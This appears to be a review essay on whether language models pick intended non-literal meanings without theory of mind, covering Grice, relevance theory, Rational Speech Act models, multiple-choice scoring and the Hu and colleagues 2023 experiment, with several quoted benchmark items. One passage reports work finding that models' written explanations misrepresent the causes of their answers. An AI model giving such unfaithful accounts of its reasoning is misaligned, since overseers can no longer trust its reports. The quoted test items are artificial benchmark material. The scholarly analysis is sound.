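# Can language models pick the intended non-literal meaning of an utterance from text alone, without theory of mind?

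## The question and the terms it turns on

A person who says "It's cold in here" may be describing the temperature of a room or asking someone to turn on the heater. The description is the literal interpretation, which follows from the words and grammar alone. The request is a pragmatic interpretation, a meaning the speaker intends in context that goes beyond or against the literal one. The sentence alone does not show which the speaker means. The linguist Napoleon Katsos contrasts a speaker who wants to relax in the room with one who has come to store perishable food and presumably wants the room to be cold.

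A long tradition in the study of language holds that listeners work out the intended meaning by reasoning about the speaker's mind. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text and have no component built for such reasoning, yet they often choose the intended meaning too. In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022; final version 2023) took this as a sign that pragmatic behaviour can emerge "without explicitly constructed representations of mental states". The strength of that conclusion depends on what the quoted phrase rules out.

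Noveck (2004) defines pragmatics as the study of how linguistic properties and context interact when people interpret utterances. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006), semantics covers the conventional meaning an expression keeps from one use to the next. The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the word implicature for something a speaker conveys without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." Barb implies that she isn't going, but she could cancel that implicature by adding that she might be able to leave early. In a scalar implicature, a speaker uses a weaker word to imply that a stronger one doesn't apply. For example, "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do, but the speaker can cancel this by adding, "Indeed, all do."

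Other kinds of non-literal speech come up throughout the research. Irony conveys the opposite of what the words state, as when a truck driver stuck in a blizzard says the weather is lovely. A metaphor describes one thing as another ("My new coworker is a block of ice"). In an indirect request, the speaker asks for something without openly requesting it. Some indirect requests use a stock formula and name the action, such as "Can you turn on the heater?" Others, such as "It's cold in here", have no stock formula and don't name the action. *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension* (Trott and Bergen, 2018) reports that people find this second type harder to process. A white lie is a polite falsehood, such as "I love the gift". White lies differ somewhat from the rest because the speaker wants the listener to accept the literal meaning. A test of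 white lies therefore involves identifying the speaker's hidden motive.

### How a language model comes to choose an answer

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call this quantity, P(token | context), the fundamental unit of the model's computation. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage:

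P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A base model has learned only to predict text. A tuned model has had further training on instructions, human feedback or both. A reasoning model is a tuned model that has also learned to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

A language model outputs next-token probabilities, so a researcher has to set up a way to turn them into a choice between meanings. For example, a prompt might describe a guest who says "It's cold in here", ask what the guest means, and list three options: (1) the guest wants the heater on, (2) the guest is describing the temperature, (3) the guest has caught a cold. Option 3 is a distractor, a wrong answer that attracts a reader who relies on a shortcut, here the repeated word "cold". The usual scoring method takes whichever of the tokens "1", "2" and "3" has the highest next-token probability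 as the model's answer. If those probabilities were 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the model would get the item right, even though other tokens had 90% of the probability.

Researchers can also score the text of each option instead of its label. In the version that *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) describes, the model sees only the question, and the score of an option is the average log-probability of its T tokens:

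score = (1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | question, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The averaging keeps an option's length from determining whether it is chosen. Many companies do not release these probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, lists Claude 3.5 and several reasoning models among the systems for which the probabilities were unavailable. For these systems, researchers have to use the model's written answer.

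These choices can change the results a good deal. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, point out that a model may be about to open with a phrase like "I believe the answer is", which leaves the label tokens with little probability, or that an initial "A" may be the first word of "A possible answer could be C". When they started the model's reply with a short phrase leading up to the answer, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 33.9% to 72.1% with no change to the model itself. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, give a more extreme case. They quoted an exam question to the small model Qwen3-4B and asked it to forecast how many readers in a hundred would get it right. In one example, the model put almost all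 its probability on "A", its own answer to the exam question, and only about five trillionths on the five permitted forecasts combined. A scorer that looks only at the permitted options would still have reported a forecast.

A poor score can also come from the question itself. Hu and Levy used two methods to test whether a model knows that "The keys to the cabinet" goes with "are". They compared the probabilities the model gave to "is" and "are", and they asked the model which word should come next. Across their tasks, models generally did as well or better when measured by probabilities, so Hu and Levy warn against treating a model's failure to answer correctly as proof that it lacks the knowledge. The same caution probably applies to pragmatics, since "What does the guest mean?" also asks the model to report on a piece of language.

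### Theory of mind, and three ways of doing without it

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wrote that an individual has one if it imputes mental states, such as purposes and beliefs, to itself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly and attributing them helps predict behaviour. They tested a chimpanzee named Sarah, who watched videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

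Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah understood what the man wanted, but they took seriously the possibility that she had recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it. There is a similar dispute over language models, which are also tested with multiple-choice questions. Hu and colleagues note that training text may follow "It's cold in here" with a description of someone closing a window. A model could learn that sequence and use it to choose the request reading without attributing a wish to anyone. Premack and Woodruff thought both explanations could apply, with association serving in highly familiar situations and theory taking over in novel ones.

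Mentalizing is the use of theory of mind. For indirect requests, Trott and Bergen divide it into two steps. The listener first gathers information about what the speaker knows or believes, then uses that information to interpret the utterance. If the speaker knows that the heater is broken, "It's cold in here" is probably not a request to turn it on.

"Without explicit mentalizing" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that nobody designed a component to represent minds. In this sense, an explicit mental-state representation is a separate variable that the computation uses to stand for what an agent believes or wants. Rational Speech Act (RSA) models, which are Bayesian models of a listener reasoning about a speaker who chooses words to inform a listener, contain such variables by construction. Engineers do not build such variables into language models, as one can check from the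 models' design. Hu and colleagues' wording fits this sense and is correct when read this way.

A much stronger reading is that the model has not learned any such representation in training either. Text is full of descriptions of what people believe, feel and want, so a system that predicts text well may benefit from keeping track of those states, even if no one designed it to. Hu and colleagues explicitly left open both this possibility and the possibility that their models relied on low-level linguistic cues and had nothing like theory of mind. Franke (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asks whether models use internal representations of this kind for pragmatic reasoning although nothing in their architecture requires it, a question that cannot be answered by examining the architecture.

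"Without theory of mind" can also mean that the model writes no reasoning about minds before it answers. It is easy to see whether a model writes such reasoning, but hard to tell what that shows about how it reached its answer. A model that outputs only "1" may still have computed something about the guest's wishes, and a model that writes "the guest wants to be warmer" may have reached its answer some other way. Hu and Levy cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which written explanations systematically misrepresented the causes of a model's answer.

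### Same answers, same computation?

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the disagreement about theory of mind in language models comes from conflating behaviour-matching with computation-matching. People infer a mental state M from an observed action A by some computation f, so that f(A) = M. Behaviour-matching means that the model arrives at the same M, and computation-matching means that it gets there by the same f.

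They illustrate the difference with multiplication. A lookup table that stores enough products will give the right answers without multiplying, and each time it fails, somebody can add the missing entry. They also imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a mark on its forehead after seeing it in a mirror. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in view. The robot passes the test, but nobody learns anything from this about self-recognition in robots or people.

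Matching human computation is not quite the same as having a theory of mind, because psychologists disagree about what people compute. On the classic view, people have something like a theory of how mental states cause actions, and they use it to infer the state from the action. Hu, Sosa and Ullman also list the proposals that people simulate what they would decide themselves and that people infer mental attributes fairly directly from observable features. If the last proposal were right for some pragmatic inferences, a model that relied on surface cues might be making those inferences roughly as people do.

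In a false-belief task, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the participant has to say where Sally will look. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solves such tasks and found a set of internal units that track whether a representation still matches the current state of the world. The same pattern of processing appeared when the outdated representation was a photograph, which involves no one's perspective. So the model gives the answer that a person with a theory of mind would give, using processing that is not specific to minds. Some readers will call that theory of mind by general-purpose means, others an absence of it, and the model's behaviour alone is not enough to settle which description is right.

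### What "text alone" includes

A text-only model works from linguistic form alone in the sense that it receives only strings of words and punctuation. It cannot feel a cold room, see the speaker shiver or hear the tone of voice that often marks irony. But text can still convey a great deal. The stories in pragmatic tests describe the situation, and some state the characters' feelings outright, as in Hu and colleagues' example "Sarah becomes angry". In Trott and Bergen's terms, a reader given that sentence doesn't have to gather information about Sarah's mental state, only use it.

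Describing a scene in words also adds hints that someone watching it would not get. Hu, Sosa and Ullman discuss a story about a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If the story adds that Sam, who finds the bag, cannot smell or taste what is in it, a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned this and conclude that Sam will have to trust the label. Writers also tend to leave out what is ordinary and obvious, so a model trained on their writing may underestimate how common it is.

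People in these experiments often read the same stories as the models, which makes the comparison fairer than it may sound. But people also draw on a lifetime of experience with other people and with physical situations, such as being in a cold room. "From text alone" therefore describes how the model got its information, which can still include information about minds.

### Three claims that need different evidence

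The claim that language models pick intended meanings without theory of mind combines three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

One claim is that models reliably select the intended reading across kinds of utterance and changes of wording. Behavioural tests can establish this if the scoring is sound, the options include the literal reading and tempting distractors, and the items are new to the model. The last condition is hard to check for commercial systems. Hu, Sosa and Ullman warn that developers may update a closed model on the items it failed, which would be like adding entries to a lookup table.

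Another claim, about mechanism, is that models do this without representing mental states. High accuracy on ordinary items is almost no help in testing this claim, because learned associations and reasoning about the speaker would lead to the same answers. Researchers need cases in which the two would lead to different answers. A speaker-knowledge manipulation keeps "It's cold in here" fixed and changes only whether the speaker knows that the heater is broken. A model that goes by what usually follows the sentence should answer the same way both times. Researchers can also use ablation, which switches off chosen units inside the model to see which abilities suffer. Failures on tests that alter the story need careful interpretation, because a harder story also makes other demands. For example, a model may get a story about a transparent bag wrong because it did not work out that people can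 see what is inside, and not because it cannot attribute beliefs.

The most ambitious claim is that theory of mind is unnecessary for this kind of understanding. For machines, a single system that reliably recovered intended meanings and demonstrably lacked theory of mind would prove it, so this claim depends on the other two. Hu and colleagues point out that a model might have mental-state representations without needing them for these tasks, so finding such representations would not refute the claim.

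Hu, Sosa and Ullman suggest that models with pragmatic abilities that failed at theory of mind would count against the idea that pragmatics strictly requires it. That seems right as a point about what is possible, but it doesn't show how people interpret utterances. That requires evidence from human listeners, who may not all do it the same way. Trott and Bergen describe one account on which adults first interpret an utterance from their own point of view and adjust to the speaker's only when they need to. On that account, a listener who is also shivering might turn on the heater without having thought about the speaker's beliefs at all.

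## What theories of pragmatic inference predict

On most theories of pragmatics, a speaker's words leave much of the meaning open. The theories differ on how much a listener has to infer about the speaker's mind to work out the rest, so they lead to different predictions about how listeners interpret two speakers who use the same words but know different things.

### Grice: an argument about the speaker

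In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) starts from the idea that conversation is normally cooperative. He divides the rules that cooperative speakers follow, or maxims, into four groups. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires (Quantity), avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for an assumption under which the speaker is still cooperating.

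In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter says only that Mr X's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. Its reader can reason as follows:

1. The letter contains less information than the job requires.
2. The writer is not refusing to cooperate, since he could simply not have written.
3. He is not short of information, since Mr X is his pupil, and he knows that the reader wants more.
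4. So he must want to convey something that he is reluctant to write down.
5. That makes sense only if he thinks Mr X is no good at philosophy, so this is what he implicates.

Almost every step is about what the writer wants, knows or thinks. Grice's general pattern also nests these mental states. The speaker knows that the listener can see which assumption is needed, and the listener knows that the speaker knows this.

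Another of Grice's examples shows how much the inference depends on what the speaker knows. A is planning a holiday and asks where a friend lives, and B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This too is less than A needs, but here A concludes that B doesn't know which town. If someone who had met Mr X only once had written the reference, step 3 would fail, and the same short letter would suggest ignorance instead of a low opinion.

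Irony also depends on what the speaker and audience know. Grice imagines a man who says "X is a fine friend" after X has betrayed his secret to a business rival. The audience knows about the betrayal and knows that the speaker does too, so it looks for a related meaning and finds the opposite one. If the speaker had not heard of the betrayal, the sentence would be sincere praise. Metaphors often depend less on such knowledge. "You are the cream in my coffee" is not literally true of anybody, so a listener can rule out the literal meaning while knowing very little about the speaker. A test that changes what the speaker knows is therefore better suited to irony than to most metaphors.

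Grice required that an implicature be capable of being worked out, but he allowed that listeners may grasp it intuitively without going through these steps. He offered what he called a "dull" explanation of why people follow the maxims, which is that they learned to as children and have kept the habit. He hoped to show that following them is also rational, but was unsure whether he could. His theory therefore covers what would justify an interpretation but not how a listener arrives at it, so a listener who got there by habit would not be a counterexample.

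### Sperber and Wilson: a specialised kind of mind-reading

Sperber and Wilson (2002), in *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, agree with Grice that interpreting an utterance means attributing an intention to the speaker, but they doubt that people actually follow the steps he describes. They find it hard to imagine even adults making such long chains of inference, and infants who cannot yet talk already take part in this kind of communication. Grice's analysis also involves several layers of mental states, yet two-year-olds fail ordinary false-belief tasks.

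They also argue that general mind-reading would not be enough to work out what a speaker means. An observer can explain an ordinary action by asking what effect the person could have foreseen and wanted, and assuming that this was the aim. But the effect a speaker wants is for the listener to recognise the speaker's intention, so the listener can't identify the effect first and infer the intention from it. There are also far more things a person might mean than things a person might be doing.

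Sperber and Wilson therefore propose a mechanism within mind-reading that deals only with communication. They compare it to an infant's ability to tell what someone is looking at from the direction of their gaze, which does not seem to require reasoning about how eyes work. Before their proposal, theorists had assumed that pragmatics belonged to the mind's general-purpose reasoning, according to Mazzarella's *Pragmatics, modularity and epistemic vigilance* (2016).

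The mechanism relies on relevance. Information is more relevant to a person the more it improves their knowledge or plans and the less effort it takes to process. Speakers want attention, so they have a reason to make their utterances as relevant as their abilities and preferences allow. A listener can therefore consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first one that is relevant enough.

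For example, Peter asks whether he and Mary can trust John to do as they tell him and defend their department's interests. Mary answers, "John is a soldier!" Peter's question has already brought trust and obedience to mind, so he thinks first of a soldier's devotion to duty and loyalty to a team, and stops there without considering whether John is in the army. If he had asked what John does for a living, the same procedure would have led him to the literal interpretation.

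A system trained on text could plausibly imitate this part of the process, since words about loyalty and words about jobs make different continuations likely. For Sperber and Wilson, however, the whole process is mind-reading. It produces a hypothesis about what the speaker means, which has to fit what the listener knows of the speaker. They add that assumptions about relevance are built into the procedure, so listeners do not use them as premises. On their theory, a listener can therefore read a speaker's mind without spelling out the speaker's reasons.

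### The Rational Speech Act model

RSA models do spell out the speaker's reasons. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out the basic version in three layers:

Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)

Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, u is an utterance, and P(s) is how likely the listener thought s was beforehand. ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is literally true in s and 0 if it is false. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length. ∝ means "proportional to", so the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The literal listener only rules out states in which u is false. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead a literal listener to the true state, and the rationality parameter α sets how strong this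 preference is. The pragmatic listener then considers how likely such a speaker would be to say u in each state. Truth, informativeness and cost in the speaker's rule correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner.

Schwarz's *RSA models of scalar implicature* gives a simple example using "some" and "all". Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one in which all the students passed an exam and one in which some but not all did. The speaker can say "all" or "some", with no penalty for either. "Some" is literally true in both worlds.

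With α = 1, the calculation goes like this:

- The literal listener who hears "all" gives the all-world a probability of 1. On hearing "some", this listener gives each world 0.5.
- In the not-all world, "some" is the only true option, so the speaker always says it. In the all-world, "some" scores 0.5 and "all" scores 1, so the speaker says "some" with probability 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.
- The pragmatic listener who hears "some" gives the not-all world a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

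The probability of "not all" has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, although the word "some" does not literally exclude "all". With α = 4, the two scores in the all-world become 1/16 and 1, so the speaker says "some" there only one time in 17. The probability of "not all" then rises to 17/18, or about 0.94.

All this assumes that the speaker knows the results. For a speaker who may not, Scontras and colleagues replace the true state with an average over the states that the speaker considers possible:

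S₁(u | x) ∝ exp(α × E[log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

Here x is what the speaker has observed, and E is the average, weighted by the speaker's beliefs after observing it. A speaker who has seen no results can't rule out that someone failed. If someone did, "all" is false, so L₀ is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. That makes the average minus infinity too, so the speaker never says "all". This speaker says "some" whichever world is real, so the listener learns nothing from it, and the probability of "not all" stays at 0.5.

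If the listener thinks there is an even chance that the speaker knows the results, the probability that the speaker says "some" in the all-world is ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 1 = 2/3 (again with α = 1). The probability of "not all" is then 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Raising α to 4 increases this only to about 0.65, and no value of α can raise it above 2/3. Hearing "some" also lowers the listener's probability that the speaker knows the results from 0.5 to 0.4, while hearing "all" raises it to 1.

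The 0.6 figure depends on how one models uncertainty. Scontras and colleagues also describe a speaker who picks one possible world at random from their beliefs and describes it. Such a speaker sometimes says "all" without knowing that it is true, which raises the figure to 0.625.

An implicature can also change what a listener believes without changing which world seems more likely. If the listener had started 90% sure that everyone passed, hearing "some" would raise the probability of "not all" from 0.1 to 0.25 (with α = 1 and an informed speaker). A multiple-choice test that recorded only the more likely world would miss this shift.

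Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, used a model of this kind to derive more detailed predictions and tested them on people. Suppose a speaker has looked at two of three apples and says that one of them is red, where "one" literally means "at least one". The listener can nearly rule out that all three are red, because the speaker would then have seen two red apples and could have said "two". But the apple the speaker hasn't seen may be red, so a total of one and a total of two both remain likely. The model therefore predicts a partial implicature. Goodman and Stuhlmüller point out that strongly modular theories, which place scalar implicature inside the semantics of the language, do not predict such effects from a listener's general knowledge about the speaker.

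The basic RSA model can only strengthen a literal meaning. It gives zero probability to any world in which the utterance is false, so it can't account for irony or exaggeration. Extended models let the listener also infer what the speaker is trying to communicate. In an example from Scontras and colleagues, a customer claims to have paid a million dollars for a coffee. A listener who knows that this is almost impossible concludes that the customer is expressing annoyance, and that the coffee probably cost more than usual. Models of irony and metaphor work similarly. Models of white lies give the speaker a second goal, making the listener feel good, and let the listener infer how much that goal matters to the speaker. RSA models thus cover more kinds of non-literal speech by adding variables about the speaker's mind. This shows that such variables are sufficient for these interpretations,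 but not that they are necessary.

### Accounts that need less mentalizing

Alternatively, listeners may have learned what certain expressions are used for. *Two types of convention in indirect speech acts* (Morgan, 1978) distinguishes conventions of language, which give a sentence its literal meaning, from conventions of usage, which govern what people use it for. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about someone's ability, but English speakers customarily use it to ask for the salt. The implicature has become attached to the expression, so a listener does not have to compute it.

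The philosopher John Searle explained why a question about ability can serve as a request. A speaker can only sensibly ask for something the listener is able to do, so asking about that ability suggests a request. This is compatible with Morgan's view, because such reasoning may explain how a form came into use even if people no longer need the reasoning to understand it. Simons and Zollman (2019), in *Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts*, develop this idea within David Lewis's theory of convention, using English indirect requests as their main case.

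In *Two Constraints on Speech Act Ambiguity*, Hinkelman and Allen proposed a similar division of labour for computers. In their system, features such as the sentence's mood and the verb's form suggest a range of possible speech acts, and reasoning about the speaker's plans then eliminates the unsuitable ones. The system doesn't need extended reasoning about plans for familiar forms. Language models have very large amounts of text from which to learn such features.

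Convention might explain some implicatures too. Grice noted that "X is meeting a woman this evening" normally suggests, without any special context, that she is not X's wife, mother or sister. Some theorists treat the step from "some" to "not all" as a similar default. Sperber and Wilson object that default rules typically produce implicatures where there are none, and can't explain implicatures that depend on particular circumstances. Requests with no stock formula, such as "It's cold in here", are hard to explain by convention.

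Other accounts replace reasoning about the speaker with simpler processes. François Recanati's *Literal Meaning* (2004) distinguishes primary from secondary pragmatic processes. Primary processes work out what the speaker has said through association, without reasoning about the speaker's intentions. When a waiter says "The ham sandwich left without paying", the listener thinks directly of the customer who ordered it. Secondary processes infer implicatures from what the speaker has said, and these involve the speaker's intentions. On this view, a purely associative system could understand the waiter but should have more trouble with Grice's reference letter.

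Mikhail Kissine, in *From Utterances to Speech Acts* (2013), argues that listeners can understand some speech acts without attributing complex communicative intentions to the speaker. They can often rely on what is relevant from their own point of view. For example, a listener who is also shivering might interpret "It's cold in here" this way. Trott and Bergen cite work by Kissine and colleagues in which autistic children understood and complied with indirect requests.

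Paula Rubio-Fernandez makes a more moderate case in *Pragmatic markers* (2021). Small words such as "this" and "the" direct a listener's attention or signal that both people already know what the speaker is talking about, and listeners process them automatically. This processing is still a form of sensitivity to other minds, but it takes little effort. Hu and colleagues likewise contrast mentalizing, which may take effort, with heuristics that take less, and leave open when people rely on each.

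Conversation may also reduce the need for mentalizing. Trott and Bergen describe a proposal by Pickering and Garrod that people who talk to each other gradually come to use the same words and sentence structures, which leads them to understand the situation in similar ways. Each person can then usually interpret the other correctly from their own point of view, and they can repair the occasional misunderstanding. Pickering and Garrod allow for deliberate mentalizing in unusual cases such as deception. A model that reads a short story and answers a question about it can't repair misunderstandings through conversation, so it can't benefit from this process as people do.

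### Can text teach a system about intentions?

These accounts all concern listeners who live among other people. Separately, researchers disagree about whether text alone could teach a system anything about what speakers intend.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), argue that a system trained only on text could not work out what a speaker means. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to express. These intents concern something outside language, and the system's training data contains only the expressions. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It becomes so good at predicting their messages that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. Then the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of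 some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it has never encountered bears or sticks.

Jacob Andreas, in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), reaches a different conclusion by looking at where text comes from. Authors write what they write because of what they believe and want, so a system that infers those states can predict the rest of the text better. After a restaurant review opens with a complaint about the service, for example, a good predictor will expect an annoyed reviewer to go on complaining. The reasoning can be written as follows, where m stands for a set of beliefs and goals that the author might have:

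P(next | text) = Σ P(m | text) × P(next | text, m), summed over all m

The terms on the right resemble an RSA listener's reasoning, with an inference about a mind followed by a prediction of what that mind would produce. But training rewards a model only for predicting the left side accurately. The equation shows why a model might benefit from representing the author's mental states, but it doesn't show that the model has to, since it could also arrive at the same predictions through many narrower regularities.

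Hu and colleagues suggest some forms such regularities might take. Writers rarely explain why a character told a white lie, but they may describe how the character felt. Ironic remarks often clash in tone with the events around them. A remark that breaks one of Grice's maxims may stand out because it is long, oddly constructed or off topic. Hu and colleagues doubt that this last kind of cue would be enough to infer what the speaker meant. For example, a model could detect that a reference letter is strangely short without being able to infer the reason.

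Both arguments are about what is possible in principle. Bender and Koller's is strongest for meanings that depend on direct contact with the world, but less convincing for beliefs and goals, which writers describe at length. They could reply that such descriptions are only more text, but these tests only require a system to learn how descriptions of what people know relate to descriptions of what they mean, and text contains plenty of evidence about that.

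### A test that separates the theories

Imagine a collection of stories about exam results. The speakers in them behave like the RSA speaker above with α = 1, half of them know the results and half do not, all-worlds and not-all worlds are equally common, and every story later reveals what happened. Three listeners learn from these stories or reason about them. One records only how often "some" turns out to go with "not all". Another keeps separate records for stories that say the speaker has seen the results and stories that say the speaker has not. The third is an RSA listener. Their probabilities for "not all" after hearing "some" would be:

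| Listener | Speaker has seen the results | Speaker has not seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Records only the word and its usual meaning | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also records what the story says the speaker saw | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| RSA listener | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A learner that only pairs utterances with their usual meanings gives the same answer in both columns, so changing only what the speaker knows distinguishes it from an RSA listener. Trott and Bergen apply the same logic to people in the broken heater example. If people's interpretations stayed the same whatever the speaker knew, that would count against mentalizing.

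In Trott and Bergen's stories, the heater is broken in both versions and the reader always knows it. The versions differ only in whether the speaker was present when this was revealed. If the heater worked in only one version, a reader could change interpretation just by thinking about what would be useful to do, as Kissine's listener might, without considering the speaker's beliefs. The utterance should not be a conventional way of making a request, because a reader may interpret "Can you turn on the heater?" as a request from its form alone, whatever the speaker knows.

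A listener whose interpretation does not change with what the speaker knew may still have a theory of mind. The listener may not have noticed what the speaker knew, or may have noticed but not used it. Sperber and Wilson's theory also allows for this, since a listener who stops at the first sufficiently relevant interpretation may never consider what the speaker saw.

Even if a language model's interpretation changes with the speaker's knowledge, that change also would not prove that the model explicitly represents what the speaker knows. The second listener in the table gives exactly the same answers as the RSA listener using only two sets of records. It has no general concept of knowledge and does not reason about why an informed speaker would avoid "some". A language model trained on enough text could learn the same dependence on the speaker's knowledge from phrases such as "she hadn't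 heard" and "he had checked".

Researchers can make this kind of learning less plausible by conveying the speaker's ignorance in unfamiliar ways, for example by having the speaker leave the building just before someone opens the envelope with the results. They can also use the three apples case, where a rule such as "ignorant speakers imply nothing" gives the wrong answer. As another control, they can make the speaker unaware of something irrelevant, such as a broken radio, which should not affect the interpretation of "It's cold in here". A model that passed all these tests would need something more general than a record for each phrase, although it could still have learned this from text alone.

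## The 2023 experiment behind the claim

The claim that pragmatic behaviour can emerge without explicitly constructed representations of mental states comes from an experiment that did not vary what speakers knew. Hu and colleagues gave seven language models multiple-choice questions that Sammy Floyd and others had written for a study of people, and compared the models' answers with those of 374 people. They tested whether the models chose the intended meaning, made the same kinds of mistakes as people, and relied on the same cues. They queried OpenAI's models in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the questions.

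### Seven kinds of question

The questions cover seven phenomena, with 20 to 40 items each. In most items, a story of one to three sentences leads up to a character's remark, and the reader has to say what the character meant or why they said it.

| Phenomenon | Sample item | Correct answer | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lies | Henry switches off the TV and picks up a textbook. When his mother comes in, he tells her he has been reading. | He doesn't want to get into trouble for not studying. | 4 |
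| Indirect requests | Nate's wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" | She wants him to take the garbage out. | 4 |
| Irony | While his children fight in the car, a father says how pleasant it is. | He doesn't want to listen to their arguments. | 4 |
| Conversational maxims | Leslie asks Jane about a man she was with last night, and Jane praises the latte. | Jane doesn't want to discuss it. | 4 |
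| Metaphor | "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts." | They buy stocks in the hope of future profit. | 5 |
| Humour | A shop attendant offers to cut Martha's pie into four or eight pieces. | "Four pieces, please; I'm on a diet." | 5 |
| Coherence | Cleo brushes against a table with a vase on it. She decides to study harder. | The sentences don't form a coherent story. | 2 |

The humour and coherence items don't ask what a speaker meant, so only the other five phenomena bear directly on the claim. "White lies" is a loose label for one of these five. Hu and colleagues call the items polite deceits, but in the item about Henry, he is protecting himself rather than his mother's feelings.

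The wrong options correspond to mistakes a reader might make. In the item about the latte, the literal option is that Jane thinks the latte is the best in town. One distractor, that the man makes unbelievable lattes, only combines words from the conversation. Another, that a coffee break is a bad time to discuss men, goes beyond the literal meaning but is not the intended meaning.

The set is small. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, left out five jokes whose puns did not work in Chinese and reused the other 165 items, which puts the total at 170. Floyd and colleagues made some items hard on purpose, to bring out differences among people, so Hu and colleagues warn that the set may not be suitable as an ordinary benchmark.

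At least one of the official answers is debatable. A teacher says of a new student who did poorly on her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The official answer is that the teacher means the student is not very clever. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, suggest that a reader might need more context to be sure. The teacher may have met the student and may sincerely disagree with the exam result.

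### The models and the scoring

The smallest model, and the only base model, was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two sizes of Flan-T5 (250 million and 3 billion parameters) and two of Tk-Instruct (3 billion and 11 billion) had further training on large collections of tasks with written instructions. The other two models, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, were text-ada-001, with an estimated 350 million parameters, and text-davinci-002, whose size OpenAI had not disclosed.

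The models received nearly the same instructions as the people, with no solved examples. Hu and colleagues removed the request to answer as quickly as possible and added a sentence listing the permitted answers, such as 1, 2, 3 or 4. They scored the answers by the probability each model gave to those numbers as the next token, so the models did not write anything.

A model may favour a particular number whatever the question is. If the correct answer usually came first, a model that always gave "1" the highest probability would appear to understand irony. To control for this, Hu and colleagues put the options of each item in five random orders, so that such a model would be right only about a quarter of the time with four options.

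The choice of scoring method matters here too. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, tested this on the same items, using text-davinci-002, the larger Flan-T5 and two other models. They compared five methods:

- letting the model write an answer and judging it by hand
- scoring the probability of each option's text
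- scoring the probability of each option's label, as Hu and colleagues did
- having the model rate each option on a five-point scale
- measuring how similar the model's internal representation of each option is to that of the story

The results varied considerably. For text-davinci-002, which of the first three methods gave the highest score depended on the phenomenon. Label scoring was the most stable overall and gave the best results for three of the four models. Hu and colleagues' method was therefore a reasonable but favourable choice, since some other methods would have given the same models lower scores. The experiment can no longer be repeated exactly because OpenAI has withdrawn access to text-davinci-002.

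### One ironic remark, option by option

The irony item in the table shows why a correct answer says little about how a model reached it. It is a holiday, and Stefan and Kim are in the back seat of the car, fighting all the time. Their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The reader has to decide what he wants to convey:

- **He does not want to listen to his kids' arguments.** This is the correct answer.
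- **He enjoys listening to his kids fighting.** This is the literal option. It takes "pleasant" at face value and applies it to what is happening in the car.
- **The air conditioning gives them some needed cool.** This distractor attracts a reader who associates "pleasant" with temperature, although the story does not mention heat.
- **He remembers his wife's birthday.** This has nothing to do with the remark. At most, a reader might connect it with the holiday.

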